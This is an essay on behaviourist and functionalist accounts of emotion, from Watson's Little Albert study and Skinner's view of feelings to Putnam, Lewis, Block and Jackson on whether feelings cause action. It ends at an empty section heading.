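# Behaviourism about emotion and the causal power of feelings

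## Behaviourist accounts of emotion, 1913 to 1989

Behaviourism about emotion is a family of views in psychology and philosophy that explain or define emotions by behaviour and its external causes, without treating feelings as causes. It developed in the first half of the twentieth century, mostly in the United States, and was debated again when engineers began to build robots that display emotion. Such a robot might cower and retreat as a frightened person does, but experience nothing. The neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs argued in 2005 that its builder, by leaving out the experience, has accepted behaviourism, and that behaviourism must be wrong because feelings help to move us to act. Whether the charge is fair depends on what behaviourists believed about feelings, which changed over time.

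A woman opens a packet of fish, smells that it has spoiled, feels disgust and refuses to eat it. Her *feeling* is her conscious experience of disgust. Her *emotion state* is an inner state that links many kinds of situation (rotten fish, a dirty glass, an open wound) to many kinds of response (refusing, wrinkling the nose, washing), whether or not she feels it. *Behaviourism* explains her refusal by the smell and her past dealings with bad food, or else defines her disgust as a tendency to refuse such things. *Functionalism* defines a mental state by its causes and effects, including other inner states. On that view, her disgust is whatever state the smell produces in her that then produces the refusal and other inner states, such as a worry about the rest of the food in the fridge. *Epiphenomenalism* is the view that the brain produces feelings but that feelings cause nothing. On that view,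 the woman does feel disgust, but she would have refused the fish without feeling it.

Whether an inner state of disgust causes the refusal is a separate question from whether the conscious feeling contributes. A psychologist can firmly believe that the inner state is a cause and still think the conscious feeling has no effect, so evidence for an inner cause is not by itself evidence that feelings have causal power.

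Behaviourism comes in three forms. Methodological behaviourism is the rule that scientists should study behaviour and keep consciousness out of both their evidence and their explanations. A scientist can follow this rule without any opinion on whether feelings exist. Radical behaviourism, the position of the American psychologist B. F. Skinner, accepts feelings as events inside the skin but holds that the environment explains them and that action never originates in them. Logical behaviourism is a claim about meaning, on which to call someone angry is to describe how that person is disposed to behave. Philosophers usually call Gilbert Ryle of Oxford a logical behaviourist, though the label fits him imperfectly.

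### Watson's rule for psychology

John B. Watson had experimented on animals for nearly twelve years when he presented his programme in a lecture at Columbia University in 1913. Wozniak (1997) notes in *Commentary on "Psychology as the Behaviorist View It"* that later psychologists grew up in a discipline that defined itself as the "science of behavior". Many writers call the lecture a manifesto, but Reese (2013) finds in *Influences of John B. Watson's Behaviorism on Child Psychology* that it had little direct impact on the traditional child psychology of the time.

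The psychology that Watson attacked treated an emotion as a mental state that a trained observer could inspect by looking inward, reporting how many elementary constituents it had, where they lay, how intense they were and in what order they appeared. Watson's main complaint in *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it* (1913) was that nobody could settle a disagreement between two such observers. A chemist who fails to reproduce a result looks for a fault in the apparatus or the chemicals, but a psychologist who failed to reproduce an introspective report was told that his introspection was untrained. Feeling was one of Watson's examples. Some psychologists took feelings to be attitudes, others took them to be groups of organic sensations, and a larger group took them to be new elements equal in rank to sensations.

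Watson argued that psychology "must discard all reference to consciousness" and aim to predict and control behaviour. In a finished psychology, scientists could predict the response from the stimulus and infer the stimulus from the response. He illustrated the change with colour vision. An experimenter feeds an animal at one coloured light and punishes it at another until it reliably goes to the light with the food. The older psychologist would then ask whether the animal sees two colours or two shades of grey. Watson asked instead whether it responds to the difference in wavelength or in brightness, which control experiments can decide. He wanted to study people in the same way. A man with defective colour vision may insist that two lights are the same red, but if he can learn to avoid the one that brings punishment, he is responding to some difference between them. Applied to fear, this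 method means studying which events make a child cry and draw back, and how experience adds to those events, rather than what the child's fear is like.

In 1913 Watson denied that science needs feelings, but he took no position on whether they exist or cause anyone to act. He held that assuming consciousness to be present or absent anywhere in the animal kingdom changes no problem about behaviour. He said he did not know whether his programme would leave a world of "pure psychics" unexplained, and he declined to pursue the question because it led into metaphysics. He granted that consciousness is the tool with which all scientists work, but refused to make it an object of study.

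Watson went further in one footnote, suggesting that thinking may consist of faint movements of the speech muscles. Mental images would then be "a mental luxury (even if it really exists)" with no function at all. This is close to epiphenomenalism, but it concerns images, not emotions, and Watson put it forward as a hypothesis. His description of behaviourism in the same lecture as "the only consistent and logical functionalism" can mislead a modern reader. He meant the American school that asked what conscious processes are good for, not the later doctrine in the fish example, which has no part in his argument.

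Edward Titchener, the leading American defender of introspection, wrote a reply to Watson, part of which appears in *John Watson On Psychology as the Behaviorist Views It* (2018). He summarised behaviourism's subject matter as the changes that stimulation produces in muscles and glands through the sense organs and nerves. That is a fair description of how Watson went on to treat emotion.

### Emotion as an inherited bodily reaction

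In his 1919 textbook *Psychology from the Standpoint of a Behaviorist*, Watson defined an emotion as an inherited pattern of reaction that involves deep changes in the whole body, especially the viscera and glands. He called it a pattern because the parts of the reaction appear fairly constantly, and in roughly the same order, each time the stimulus occurs. He distinguished emotion from instinct by where the reaction has its effect. He counted blushing as emotion because it changes only the body of the person who blushes, and grasping or fending off an object as instinct because it adjusts the whole animal to something outside it.

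By this definition, the woman's disgust at the spoiled fish would be her nausea, her salivation and the movements of her stomach. Oddly, pushing the plate away would be an instinct or a habit rather than part of her disgust. Emotion in this sense is itself a kind of behaviour, mostly out of sight, rather than a hidden cause of behaviour. Later behaviourists followed Watson. McGill and Welch (1946) observed that they increasingly tended to equate emotions with visceral reactions, and that they neglected the adaptive side of emotion that Darwin had discussed.

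The idea had a precursor in the James-Lange theory, which William James and the Danish physician Carl Lange developed in the nineteenth century. They argued that the body reacts to danger first, and that the feeling of fear is our awareness of that reaction. This reverses the common-sense view that we tremble because we are afraid. Floyd Allport stated the consequence in his 1924 textbook, *Social Psychology*, where he wrote that felt fear depends on the bodily reaction but "in no way initiates nor directs it". He accepted that people feel afraid, but thought the feeling came too late to start the reaction.

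A feeling that comes too late to cause the first reaction may still affect what a person does next. Someone who notices that she is frightened may then take a breath, leave the room or ask for help, and the James-Lange theory is consistent with the feeling helping to cause those acts. Allport also noted that nobody had said which bodily pattern goes with which emotion, a weakness that Watson's definition shares.

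### Little Albert

In 1917, Watson and his collaborator J. J. B. Morgan proposed that infants start life with only three emotional reactions: fear, rage and love. Adults react emotionally to thousands of things, so Watson and Rayner argued in *Conditioned Emotional Reactions* (1920) that there must be some simple way in which new stimuli come to produce the old reactions. They looked for it in a kind of conditioning in which an experimenter repeatedly presents a neutral stimulus together with one that already produces a reaction, until the neutral stimulus produces the reaction on its own.

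Their subject was one infant, Albert B., whose mother worked as a wet nurse in the hospital where he had lived almost from birth. They chose him partly because he was healthy and placid and rarely cried. At about nine months they showed him a white rat, a rabbit, a dog, a monkey, masks, cotton wool and burning newspapers, and he feared none of them. But when one experimenter struck a steel bar with a hammer behind him, he flinched, and at the third blow he burst into tears.

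The conditioning began when Albert was eleven months old. Watson and Rayner presented the rat and struck the bar just as his hand touched it. They did this twice on the first day and five times a week later, mixing in trials with the rat alone. After those seven pairings, Albert cried at the sight of the rat alone, turned away and crawled off so fast that the experimenters had trouble catching him before he reached the edge of the table. Five days later he also withdrew from the rabbit, the dog and a sealskin coat, and more mildly from cotton wool. He reacted badly to a Santa Claus mask as well. He still played happily with his wooden blocks, which the experimenters offered between trials to check that he was not simply upset by the room. After a thirty-one-day gap, the mask, the coat and the animals still disturbed him, though less, and at one point he reached out and handled the rabbit's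 ear.

This is thin evidence for a law of emotional learning. The study had one child, no comparison child who heard the noise without the rat, and no scale for scoring fear, only the experimenters' notes and a film. The reaction kept fading, and Watson and Rayner "freshened" it by striking the bar again. They also paired the noise directly with the rabbit and the dog, so Albert's later reactions to those animals cannot count as having spread from the rat. In one session the dog barked three times within inches of his face. When Albert was close to tears he tended to suck his thumb, which calmed him, and the experimenters repeatedly pulled it out to get the reaction they wanted to film. Beck and his co-authors (2009) cite earlier critics of the study's rigour and ethics. The ethical objection is hard to answer. Watson and Rayner had hesitated before frightening a baby, but reassured themselves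 that he would pick up such fears anyway once he left the sheltered nursery for the rougher life of a home. Albert then left the hospital before they had tried to undo the conditioning.

Textbooks still used the study. *Whatever Happened to Little Albert?* (Harris, 2013; first published in 1979) describes how writers on development, abnormal psychology and behaviour therapy all used Albert to show that conditioning applies to human emotion, though Harris himself writes only of an "attempted" conditioning. A similar procedure gave less support when Horace English tried it in 1929. Reese remarks that English persisted doggedly with a stimulus that turned out to be ineffective.

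Even a flawless version of the experiment could not have shown whether feelings cause behaviour. Watson and Rayner recorded falling, whimpering and crawling away, and they explained these by the earlier pairing of the rat with the noise of a struck bar. Someone who believes in the causal power of feelings would expect the same observations, because on that view the noise made Albert feel afraid, the rat came to make him feel afraid, and he crawled away because he felt it. The study gives some support to the claim that psychologists can produce and describe fear without mentioning experience, but none to the claim that experience has no effects.

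### Measuring anxiety by what stops

The Little Albert experiment did not quantify fear. "Some Quantitative Properties of Anxiety", a 1941 paper by William Estes and Skinner, did so by measuring how much a threat disrupted steady, ordinary behaviour.

In Estes and Skinner's experiment, hungry rats pressed a lever for food on a fixed-interval schedule. The first press after four minutes delivered a pellet, and then the clock started again. Rats on such a schedule press at a fairly predictable rate from day to day. Estes and Skinner then introduced a tone that lasted three minutes at first and five minutes later on, and ended with an electric shock. The rat could do nothing about the shock, and the tone did not change the food schedule, so the rat gained nothing by stopping its presses.

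After repeated pairings of the tone and shock, the rats pressed the lever much more slowly while the tone was on. After the shock, they pressed faster than usual for a while, which made up for much of the slowdown. When the experimenters left the tone on for a long period with no shock at the end, the slowing wore off, but it had returned almost completely by the next day. Estes and Skinner defined anxiety as an emotional state that arises in response to a stimulus that has come before a disturbing one in the past, and they measured it by the drop in pressing.

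Psychologists now call the effect conditioned suppression and usually express it as a suppression ratio, B / (A + B). A is the number of presses in a period just before the tone, and B is the number in an equally long period during the tone. A rat that ignores the tone scores 0.5, and a rat that stops pressing altogether scores 0. A rat that makes 30 presses before the tone and 10 during it scores 10/40, or 0.25.

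This was a real advance on watching a baby cry, because two laboratories can compare ratios and nobody has to judge from a face whether the animal is afraid. The measure also makes no reference to feeling, only to tones, shocks and presses. But it does not show what the slowing consists of. A crouching rat cannot press a lever, so the drop may reflect competition between two sets of movements as much as a general change in the animal. Estes and Skinner did speak of an emotional *state*, which they defined by what brings it on and what it does to behaviour. Their experiment is compatible with an inner cause of the slowing but, like the Albert study, does not show whether a conscious feeling is part of that cause.

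Skinner returned to anxiety in his textbook *Science and Human Behavior* (1953, reissued 2014). He wrote that a stimulus that regularly comes some time before a painful event has two effects. It sets off whatever behaviour has reduced such threats before, and it produces a strong emotional reaction that disturbs everything else. A man who has been badly seasick may cancel his next voyage, which is useful avoidance. He may also be unable to hold a normal conversation on the way to the port. Skinner thought the emotional reaction appeared to serve no useful purpose and might even disorganise the avoidance. Anyone who thinks feelings exist to guide action has to explain such cases.

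### Skinner's account of 1953

Skinner began his general account of emotion by reporting that extensive research had not shown that each emotion has its own pattern of responses in the glands and smooth muscles. The same responses, he added, also occur after hard exercise or in a cold wind. Scientists who concentrated on these responses could not reliably tell anger from fear, but ordinary people do so easily without knowing anything about pulse or digestion. We can tell from a letter that its writer was angry. When we walk with a friend down a dark street, we know that she is afraid even if we cannot see whether she has turned pale.

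According to Skinner, ordinary people identify an emotion by a change in what someone is likely to do. An angry man is more likely than usual to strike or insult others, and less likely to help or comfort them. A frightened man is more likely to run or hide, and less likely to venture into unfamiliar places. Skinner therefore defined an emotion as "a particular state of strength or weakness in one or more responses", brought about by one of a class of operations. The strength of a response is the probability that it will occur. An operation is something that happens to the organism, such as a sudden noise, physical restraint or the failure of an accustomed reward.

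Skinner treated a mood as a second-order probability, the probability that a circumstance will change another probability. A clerk might slam the door about once in a hundred times when he leaves a room, but about once in five after his manager has criticised his work. That increase is part of his anger. On some days a mild remark is enough to produce it, and on other days it takes an outright insult. Calling the clerk bad-tempered today means that a given remark is more likely than usual to raise the probability that he slams doors. Skinner used the word "disposition" for the long-lasting version.

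The account also has to explain why these particular responses rise and fall together. Skinner's answer for anger was that they share the consequence of damaging someone or something. Some of them are probably innate. A child may bite or strike another child without having learned to, and the other child's cry then rewards further behaviour that can hardly be innate, such as teasing or taking away toys. By adulthood, angry responses include many wounding remarks. When criticism makes an employee angry, he may turn red, stop digesting his lunch, take on a certain facial expression, slam doors, kick the cat and watch a street fight with special interest. Skinner would call all of this together, including the bodily reactions, the total emotion.

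Skinner's richest example is a man with a phobia of dead birds. The sight of one makes the man sweat and turn pale, but it also makes him run, call for someone to take the bird away, lose interest in his dinner, jump at noises, talk less and mistake an old hat on the ground for another bird. These changes may last long after the bird has gone. This is a good description of an emotion state, which one kind of event sets up and which then alters a person's whole range of behaviour. A full explanation would have to identify what persists in the man after the bird has gone, but Skinner chose not to look inside him for it.

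B. F. Skinner called the emotions, as most people talk about them, "fictional causes". For example, we say that a man ran away because he was afraid. If "afraid" means only that he was disposed to run, the explanation repeats the fact it was supposed to explain, just as "he eats because he is hungry" may describe one set of facts twice. If it means that he was in some further inner state that nobody has observed independently, we have made up a cause with exactly the properties we needed.

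Skinner also gave a general argument against inner states in an earlier chapter of the same book, with thirst as the example. He allowed that the causal chain may have three links: an outside operation (the animal goes without water), an inner condition (thirst) and behaviour (drinking). He then argued as follows.

- Scientists rarely have independent information about the inner condition. If they infer the thirst from the drinking, it cannot explain the drinking. If they infer it from the lack of water, they still need the history.
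- They cannot change the inner condition directly. To make an animal thirsty, they have to withhold water or give it salt, which brings them back to the outside operation.
- If the outside operation fixes the inner condition and the inner condition fixes the behaviour, then there must be a law that runs straight from the operation to the behaviour, and a science that finds this law can leave the inner condition out.

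The final step is simple mathematics. Write *e* for the environment, including its history, *s* for the inner state and *b* for the behaviour. If s = f(e) and b = g(s), then b = g(f(e)), which gives behaviour in terms of the environment alone. The step is valid, but the equation b = g(s) describes behaviour as depending on the inner state. Skinner's argument therefore assumes that the state causes behaviour and concludes only that a scientist need not mention it. Similarly, a law can give a car's speed in terms of the pedal alone, even though the engine turns the wheels.

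Skinner did not deny that inner states exist. He objected to them because he thought an analysis of how behaviour depends on outside conditions has no use for them. He conceded that an inner state, if scientists could observe it, would be a better variable than a person's history, because the state is present now while the history may lie far in the past. This concession is considerable because nobody has the full history of another person, and a reliable sign of the person's present state may often be the only practical guide to what they will do next. His point about control was also weaker than he made it sound. A few pages after denying that emotions are causes, he mentioned drugs that reduce the responses typical of fear and remarked on their value in battle. Such a drug works by changing the soldier, while the danger he faces stays the same.

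The section "Emotions are not causes", in the chapter on emotion, goes further than the argument about thirst. A man neglects his failing business, and his friends put this down to worry. Skinner replied that "worry" only classifies the neglect, whose real cause is the man's circumstances, and that anyone who wants to help must change those. He made one exception, which was that the man's emotion could be blamed for an ulcer, because the emotion includes reactions of the gut that may produce one, just as reckless behaviour may produce a cracked skull. Emotions can therefore cause injuries but not emotional behaviour, only because Skinner had defined an emotion as a pattern of behaviour, and a pattern cannot cause its own parts. This argument does not apply to someone who uses "worry" to mean a state of the man's brain or what he feels.

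In 1953, Skinner denied that emotions cause emotional behaviour, but he did not deny that feelings exist. His denial rested on how he defined emotion. The only claim he argued for was that a science of prediction and control can do without inner states, felt or unfelt.

### Ryle on the words for emotion

Gilbert Ryle reached a similar view of anger and vanity four years before Skinner's textbook, though he had no interest in laboratory work. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he attacked the picture of the mind as a ghost inside a machine, in which private mental events cause the body's movements. He argued that much of this picture comes from misunderstanding how mental words work.

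Ryle modelled his account of vanity on brittleness. We can explain why a window broke by saying that a stone hit it or that the glass was brittle. The stone's impact was an event that caused the breaking, but the brittleness was not an event. Calling glass brittle means stating something like a law about it, that it would shatter if something struck it hard. Similarly, saying that a man boasted at dinner because he is vain means that he boasts whenever he sees a chance to impress people. It does not mean that a twinge of vanity came just before the boast and caused it. Ryle observed that the vain man typically never feels vain.

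Ryle distinguished four things that emotion words can describe: inclinations such as vanity or patriotism, moods such as cheerfulness, agitations such as being shocked or flustered, and feelings in a narrow sense, by which he meant pangs, twinges, glows and throbs. Inclinations are long-standing tendencies, and moods are shorter-lived ones that affect everything a person does for a time. Ryle accepted that pangs and glows really occur, but he denied that they are motives. On his analysis, when we say that the woman refused the fish out of disgust, we are describing her refusal as part of a pattern in how she treats foul things, not naming a sensation that came first.

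Ryle therefore accepted that feelings exist but denied that they are the motives from which people act. He was not concerned with whether science needs them. His view was still close to that of Skinner, who also thought that when ordinary people call someone angry, they are generally talking about a predisposition. Skinner, however, wanted to find the external conditions that change the predisposition, and he was ready to replace everyday vocabulary if it hindered that work. Ryle thought that everyday vocabulary was sound and that philosophers had misread it.

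His analysis is convincing for vanity but much less so for sudden disgust or terror, where something plainly happens to a person at a particular moment. A disposition can also have a physical basis that acts as a cause. Glass is brittle because of how its molecules bond, and that structure helps cause it to break. If a person's irritability has a similar basis in the brain, the word "irritable" may describe a disposition and still lead us to an inner cause. Functionalists would soon take up this possibility.

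### Feelings as by-products

Skinner kept writing about feelings for more than thirty years after his textbook, and his last position was stricter than his first. In *The Origins of Cognitive Thought*, Skinner (1989) argued that "what is felt" is a condition of one's own body, and that the word for it almost always began as a word for whatever caused the condition. "Agony" once meant wrestling, and "anxious" comes from a word for choking. A man who says that he feels like going for a walk may mean that he feels as he did on earlier occasions when he set out for one. Skinner thought such reports can be useful because we can often learn from them what has happened to the speaker and what he may do next. But he held that the conditions people feel are "collateral effects of the causes" of their behaviour, not causes themselves.

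This differs from the three links of 1953, in which the environment acted on behaviour through the inner condition. In 1989 the environment has two separate effects, the behaviour and the felt condition, and neither causes the other. On the 1953 account, changing the felt condition directly, while leaving the person's history and surroundings alone, should change what the person does. On the 1989 account, it should make no difference. Skinner offered no experiment of this kind. His evidence in the essay was the history of about eighty words, and a word's origin cannot show what effects the thing it names has.

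The later view is effectively epiphenomenalism, though Skinner took the thing felt to be an ordinary bodily condition rather than an extra mental product of the brain. It is also hard to reconcile with other parts of the same essay. Skinner admitted there that any behavioural account has two gaps, one between the stimulus and the response and one between the consequences of an act and the lasting change they produce in behaviour, and that only brain science can fill them. So events inside the body do help to cause behaviour. He could reply that these are not the events we feel, and he did point out that no sensory nerves lead to the parts of the brain where the most important events presumably occur. That reply may well be correct for much of what the brain does, but it needs evidence in the case of fear, where much of what a person feels, such as a pounding heart or a tight stomach, comes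 from organs that do have sensory nerves.

Skinner had wavered on the point in between. In a 1967 exchange with the philosopher Brand Blanshard, he said that feelings play no part in determining conduct, and so none in explaining it. This was a stronger claim than the one he had made in 1953, when he argued that feelings were irrelevant. A few years later he suggested that people think feelings cause actions because feelings tend to occur just before we act, where a cause would be. This explanation is plausible, but his own principles give a reason to doubt that it is complete. In classical conditioning, the process that Watson and Rayner tried to demonstrate on Albert, a stimulus that regularly comes before another can acquire some of the second stimulus's power to produce a response. A tightness in the chest that has come before flight many times is such a stimulus. It could come to set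 off the running by itself, and the condition that the person feels would then be a cause of action in the same sense as the tone in Skinner's own experiment.

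## Functionalism and the causal standing of feelings, 1957 to 1998

In 1957 the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach each pointed out that what people do in a given mental state depends on what else they believe and want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the example of Gene, who believes it will rain but takes no umbrella because he enjoys singing in the rain.

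Fear raises the same difficulty. A hiker who meets a bear and thinks she can outrun it will run. Her companion is just as frightened, but he thinks that bears chase whatever runs, so he stands still. A logical behaviourist might define fear as a disposition to run unless one believes that running makes things worse. But "believes" is also a mental word and needs its own behavioural definition. How the companion acts on his belief depends on his wish to stay alive, and how he acts on that wish depends on his beliefs, so the translation into pure behaviour never ends. The behaviour can also occur without the feeling, since a skilled actor can reliably behave like someone in pain and feel nothing.

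This objection is more damaging to Ryle than to Skinner, who was not trying to translate everyday words. But critics found a similar fault in laboratory work. Experimenters usually keep their rats well below normal body weight, so they can assume the rats are hungry and want the food. Estes and Skinner's measure of anxiety relied on this assumption, because a drop in lever-pressing is weak evidence of anxiety in a rat that had no wish to press. Skinner could reply that depriving a rat of food is an external operation that an experimenter can time. That reply is harder to make for human subjects, who have to understand the instructions and want to cooperate, because no experimenter produced that understanding by applying a procedure for a known number of hours.

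### Pain without pain behaviour

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, compared mental words to the names of diseases. Doctors once recognised polio only by its symptoms. After they discovered the virus, they concluded that some patients with every symptom had never had polio. Putnam took this to show that "polio" had always meant the disease that normally causes those symptoms, not the symptoms. He thought "pain" likewise means the usual cause of wincing and groaning, so pain cannot consist of that behaviour.

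He then imagined a community of "super-spartans", who have trained themselves for ideological reasons to suppress every involuntary sign of pain. They feel pain and dislike it as much as we do, but if they mention it, they do so in a pleasant, even voice. To meet the objection that their children would still cry, Putnam supposed that after millions of years the children are born already speaking the language and sharing their parents' beliefs. In his last version, the "X-world", people refuse to admit to pain and pretend not to know the word. One of them may be thinking that he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, and that screaming would disgrace his family. If this story is coherent, the statement that someone is in pain does not entail any statement about their behaviour, even one qualified by "normally" or "probably".

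Putnam argued that evidence other than outward behaviour could show whether the X-worlders feel pain. He was answering the objection that his story is empty because nobody could ever find out. Suppose scientists could decode waves from human brains into English, and the decoded words matched what people were thinking. If the same code turned the X-worlders' waves into coherent complaints about pain, it would be reasonable to believe them. Physicists similarly infer that the sun contains cadmium from lines in its spectrum, although nobody has heated cadmium there to check.

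Putnam's argument works well against a claim about the meaning of "pain", but he did not separate the pain from how it feels. His super-spartans need a great effort of will to keep still, which suggests that something in them is pushing them to scream. An epiphenomenalist would agree and add that the push comes from the brain state that produces the pain.

### States in a machine

Putnam proposed that a mental state is a matter of how a system is organised. In *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975; first published in 1967), he separated the question of whether pains are brain states from the questions of how we know about other people's pains and how to analyse the concept of pain. He argued that pain is a functional state, which creatures with very different bodies could share.

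His model was a machine table, which is a list of rules. Each rule specifies the output and the next state for a given state and input. A toy table for fear needs only two states.

| Present state | Input | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Tap on the shoulder | Turns round | Calm |
| Calm | Loud bang | Jumps | Afraid |
| Afraid | Tap on the shoulder | Jumps | Afraid |
| Afraid | Friend's voice | Sits down | Calm |

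The same tap makes the machine turn its head in one state and jump in the other. Skinner could describe this machine without mentioning its states, by saying that it jumps at a tap if there has been a bang since it last heard a friend's voice. But with hundreds of interacting states, such a description would have to cover a very long history, while the table would only have to refer to the present, an advantage that Skinner had conceded.

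The model's drawback is that each machine state is the state of the whole system at a moment. A person can be afraid, thirsty and in love all at once, but the table has no separate entry for the fear. Most later functionalists preferred David Lewis's method, which defines many states together.

### A functional definition of fear

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, introduced his method with a story about a country-house murder. A detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body, that Y set a bomb in the attic, that X met Z in the billiard room, and so on. The listeners know nothing about X, Y and Z except what he tells them. If they then learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did exactly these things, and that no other three people did, they must conclude that X is Plum.

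Lewis suggested that words for mental states work like the detective's letters. Their story is common-sense psychology, the platitudes everyone knows about what causes what in the mind. Lewis did not write out the platitudes for fear, but a short version might run as follows.

- **Causes.** Signs of harm, such as a growl, tend to cause the belief that danger is near. That belief tends to cause fear, and so does a sudden loud noise.
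- **Effects on other states.** Fear tends to cause a desire to get away and the belief that one is afraid. It also makes a person quicker to believe that other, harmless things are dangerous.
- **Effects on action.** Fear tends to cause trembling and a racing heart. The desire to get away tends to cause running or hiding, unless a desire to stay prevents it. Orders and onlookers tend to cause the desire to stay, which tends to cause standing one's ground. The belief that one is afraid tends to cause the answer "yes" when a friend asks.

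The next step is to replace every mental word with a letter. Let *f* stand for fear, *b* for the belief that danger is near, *d* for the desire to get away, *s* for the desire to stay and *k* for the belief that one is afraid. The platitudes then become a single sentence:

> There are states f, b, d, s and k such that signs of harm tend to cause b; b and sudden loud noises tend to cause f; f tends to cause d, k, trembling and a racing heart, and makes harmless things more likely to cause b; d tends to cause running or hiding unless s prevents it; orders and onlookers tend to cause s, which tends to cause standing one's ground; and k tends to cause the answer "yes" when a friend asks about fear.

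Philosophers call this a Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey, who devised the technique. If T(f, b, d, s, k) abbreviates everything after "such that", the definition is:

> fear = the first member of the one list of states (f, b, d, s, k) for which T(f, b, d, s, k) is true.

The sentence describes each state only by its causal links to the other states, to outside events and to behaviour, so the definition is not circular. Lewis also allowed that a few of the platitudes might be wrong, in which case "fear" names the state that comes nearest to fitting them.

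A soldier who is terrified under fire may stay at his post because his comrades are watching. On Lewis's account, he has f and d, and s prevents d from making him run. On Skinner's account, fear is a raised probability of running and hiding, together with other changes in behaviour, but this soldier is no more likely to run than usual. Skinner could point to other changes, such as trembling or jumpiness, but a super-Spartan soldier would show none.

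Skinner identified fear with a pattern of behaviour, but Lewis's f is a state that produces that pattern, so on Lewis's definition "he ran because he was afraid" can be an ordinary causal explanation.

Skinner's complaint that such explanations are empty arises again here, because functionalism defines fear as something that tends to make people run. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Louise Antony and Joseph Levine (1997) replied that a state has effects beyond those that define it, and that psychologists can discover them. Pain might turn out to make people more resilient, for example. In 1972, Lewis expected physiologists to find out which neural state fills each role, though they had not yet done so. If they did, they could detect someone's fear without waiting for him to run, which would give them the independent information that Skinner said was missing.

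So functionalism again counts emotions among the causes of action. But the definition does not include what fear feels like. The belief *k* comes closest, but believing that one is afraid is not the same as feeling afraid. Ralph Adolphs and the philosopher Daniel Andler later used definitions of this kind to study emotion without studying feelings.

### Could something fill the role and feel nothing?

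In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Ned Block described functionalism as a new version of behaviourism. Behaviourists identify a mental state with a disposition to act in certain ways, and functionalists add dispositions to enter other mental states. Block argued that the faults functionalists had found in behaviourism also applied to their own theory.

In Block's best-known example, the people of China agree to copy the organisation of his mind for a while. They receive signals from an artificial body and pass messages to one another by satellite, each doing what some small part of his mind would do. If a dog growls at the body, they exchange messages in the pattern that defines fear, and the body backs away. Block thought it plain that this system would have no feelings apart from those of the people taking part. If he was right, something can fill the role of fear while feeling nothing.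 Philosophers call this the absent-qualia objection, where *qualia* means the felt qualities of experience.

Some functionalists answered that we are prejudiced against minds that are slow and spread over a continent. Others thought the example works only because we picture a very crude organisation, and that we would judge differently if we could keep all the details in mind. Sydney Shoemaker objected that if a perfect functional copy of a person could lack feelings, none of us could be sure of having any, since the copy would be just as convinced as we are that it had them.

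Many people share the intuition behind Block's example, at least about machines. In *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, McLaughlin and Rose (2018) asked ordinary people about imaginary silicon robots disposed to behave exactly like certain living creatures. The respondents largely denied that the robots would have the creatures' sensations, but they may be wrong. The robots also matched the creatures only in behaviour, and Block stipulated more than that for his nation.

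Even if Block was right about the nation, human feelings could still have effects. An electric radiator can heat a room without a flame, but the flame in a gas fire still gives heat. Similarly, in people, the feeling may be part of what fills the role. Block himself suggested that an experience might combine a functional state with a felt quality, and that this quality might be physical or chemical.

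Lewis rejected the idea that his theory left feelings out. "Pain is a feeling," he wrote in "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980), and he concluded that a theory of what makes a state pain is already a theory of how that state feels. This position is consistent, but someone persuaded by Block's nation example will say that Lewis has assumed what is in dispute.

### Jackson's case for idle feelings

The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson drew a more radical conclusion in "Epiphenomenal Qualia" (1982). He imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she goes outside and sees something red, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. If so, some facts are not physical. Jackson also thought that physical processes account for everything people do, so he concluded that felt qualities have no effect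 on the physical world.

Jackson knew how strange this sounds, since it seems obvious that we pull a hand out of the fire because it hurts. He replied that one thing can regularly follow another without being its effect. When a fist lands on a man's jaw in a film and he falls over, the projector produces both images, and the first does not cause the second. In the same way, a process in the brain may produce both the hurt and the movement of the hand. Skinner's last account of feelings had the same structure, but with the environment as the common cause.

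Lewis's reply, *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983), used Vegemite, a salty yeast spread, in place of colour. He agreed that no lesson in physiology could teach someone what it tastes like. But he thought that a person who tries it gains no information, only abilities, such as the ability to recognise the taste, imagine it and predict whether he would want a second helping. He compared this with a device that can store descriptions of patterns but can make a template only from a pattern it has met. Meeting a pattern lets the device do something new, even though it may already have had a full description. If Lewis was right, Mary learns no new fact and Jackson has no reason to add non-physical qualities to the world. Critics doubt that knowing what an experience is like is only a set of skills.

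Jackson's position also has an internal difficulty. If felt qualities have no physical effects, then Mary's delighted remark about the colour was not caused by how red looked to her. Likewise, a frightened man's report that he is afraid would not be caused by his feeling. Nor could feelings serve their proposed *monitoring function* of making an agent aware of its emotional state, since they could not do this without having some effect. Jackson later gave up the argument about Mary.

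### Pleasure, pain and evolution

William James had attacked epiphenomenalism almost a century earlier, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He was responding to the biologist Thomas Huxley, who had compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which does nothing to move the train. James observed that pleasant experiences are mostly good for us and painful ones mostly bad, with exceptions such as drunkenness. He argued that natural selection could not have produced this match if feelings did nothing. In that case, animals that enjoyed being burned and found breathing agonising would have behaved the same way and survived just as well. James concluded that feelings probably help to steer behaviour.

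Jackson replied that feelings may be an unavoidable by-product of useful processes in the brain, just as a polar bear's coat is heavy because evolution favoured warmth and warm coats are heavy, even though the weight is a disadvantage. This explains how feelings could have evolved without being useful, but it does not explain the match between how a process feels and what it does. We can explain from physics why thick fur weighs more than thin fur, but we have no comparable explanation of why the process that pulls a hand from the fire should hurt rather than please.

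An epiphenomenalist can say that laws of nature tie each kind of brain state to a particular feeling, so that when evolution selects the brain states, the feelings follow. It is then lucky that the laws pair pain with harm and pleasure with benefit. But someone who thinks that feelings are separate causes needs luck as well. Suppose that agony by its nature drew animals towards whatever caused it. Evolution would then have attached agony to food and shelter, the reverse of what we see. James's argument therefore works only if pain by its nature drives animals away from its cause, rather than merely having some effect.

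Functionalists can easily explain this match, because on their definition a state that drew animals towards its causes would not be pain. But the explanation works only if pain's functional role determines how it feels, which Block and Jackson denied. James's argument leaves epiphenomenalists with a coincidence to explain, though it does not refute their view. The argument is strongest for simple pleasures and pains. The match is much looser for fear, since people can have phobias of harmless things such as dead birds.

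### The exclusion argument

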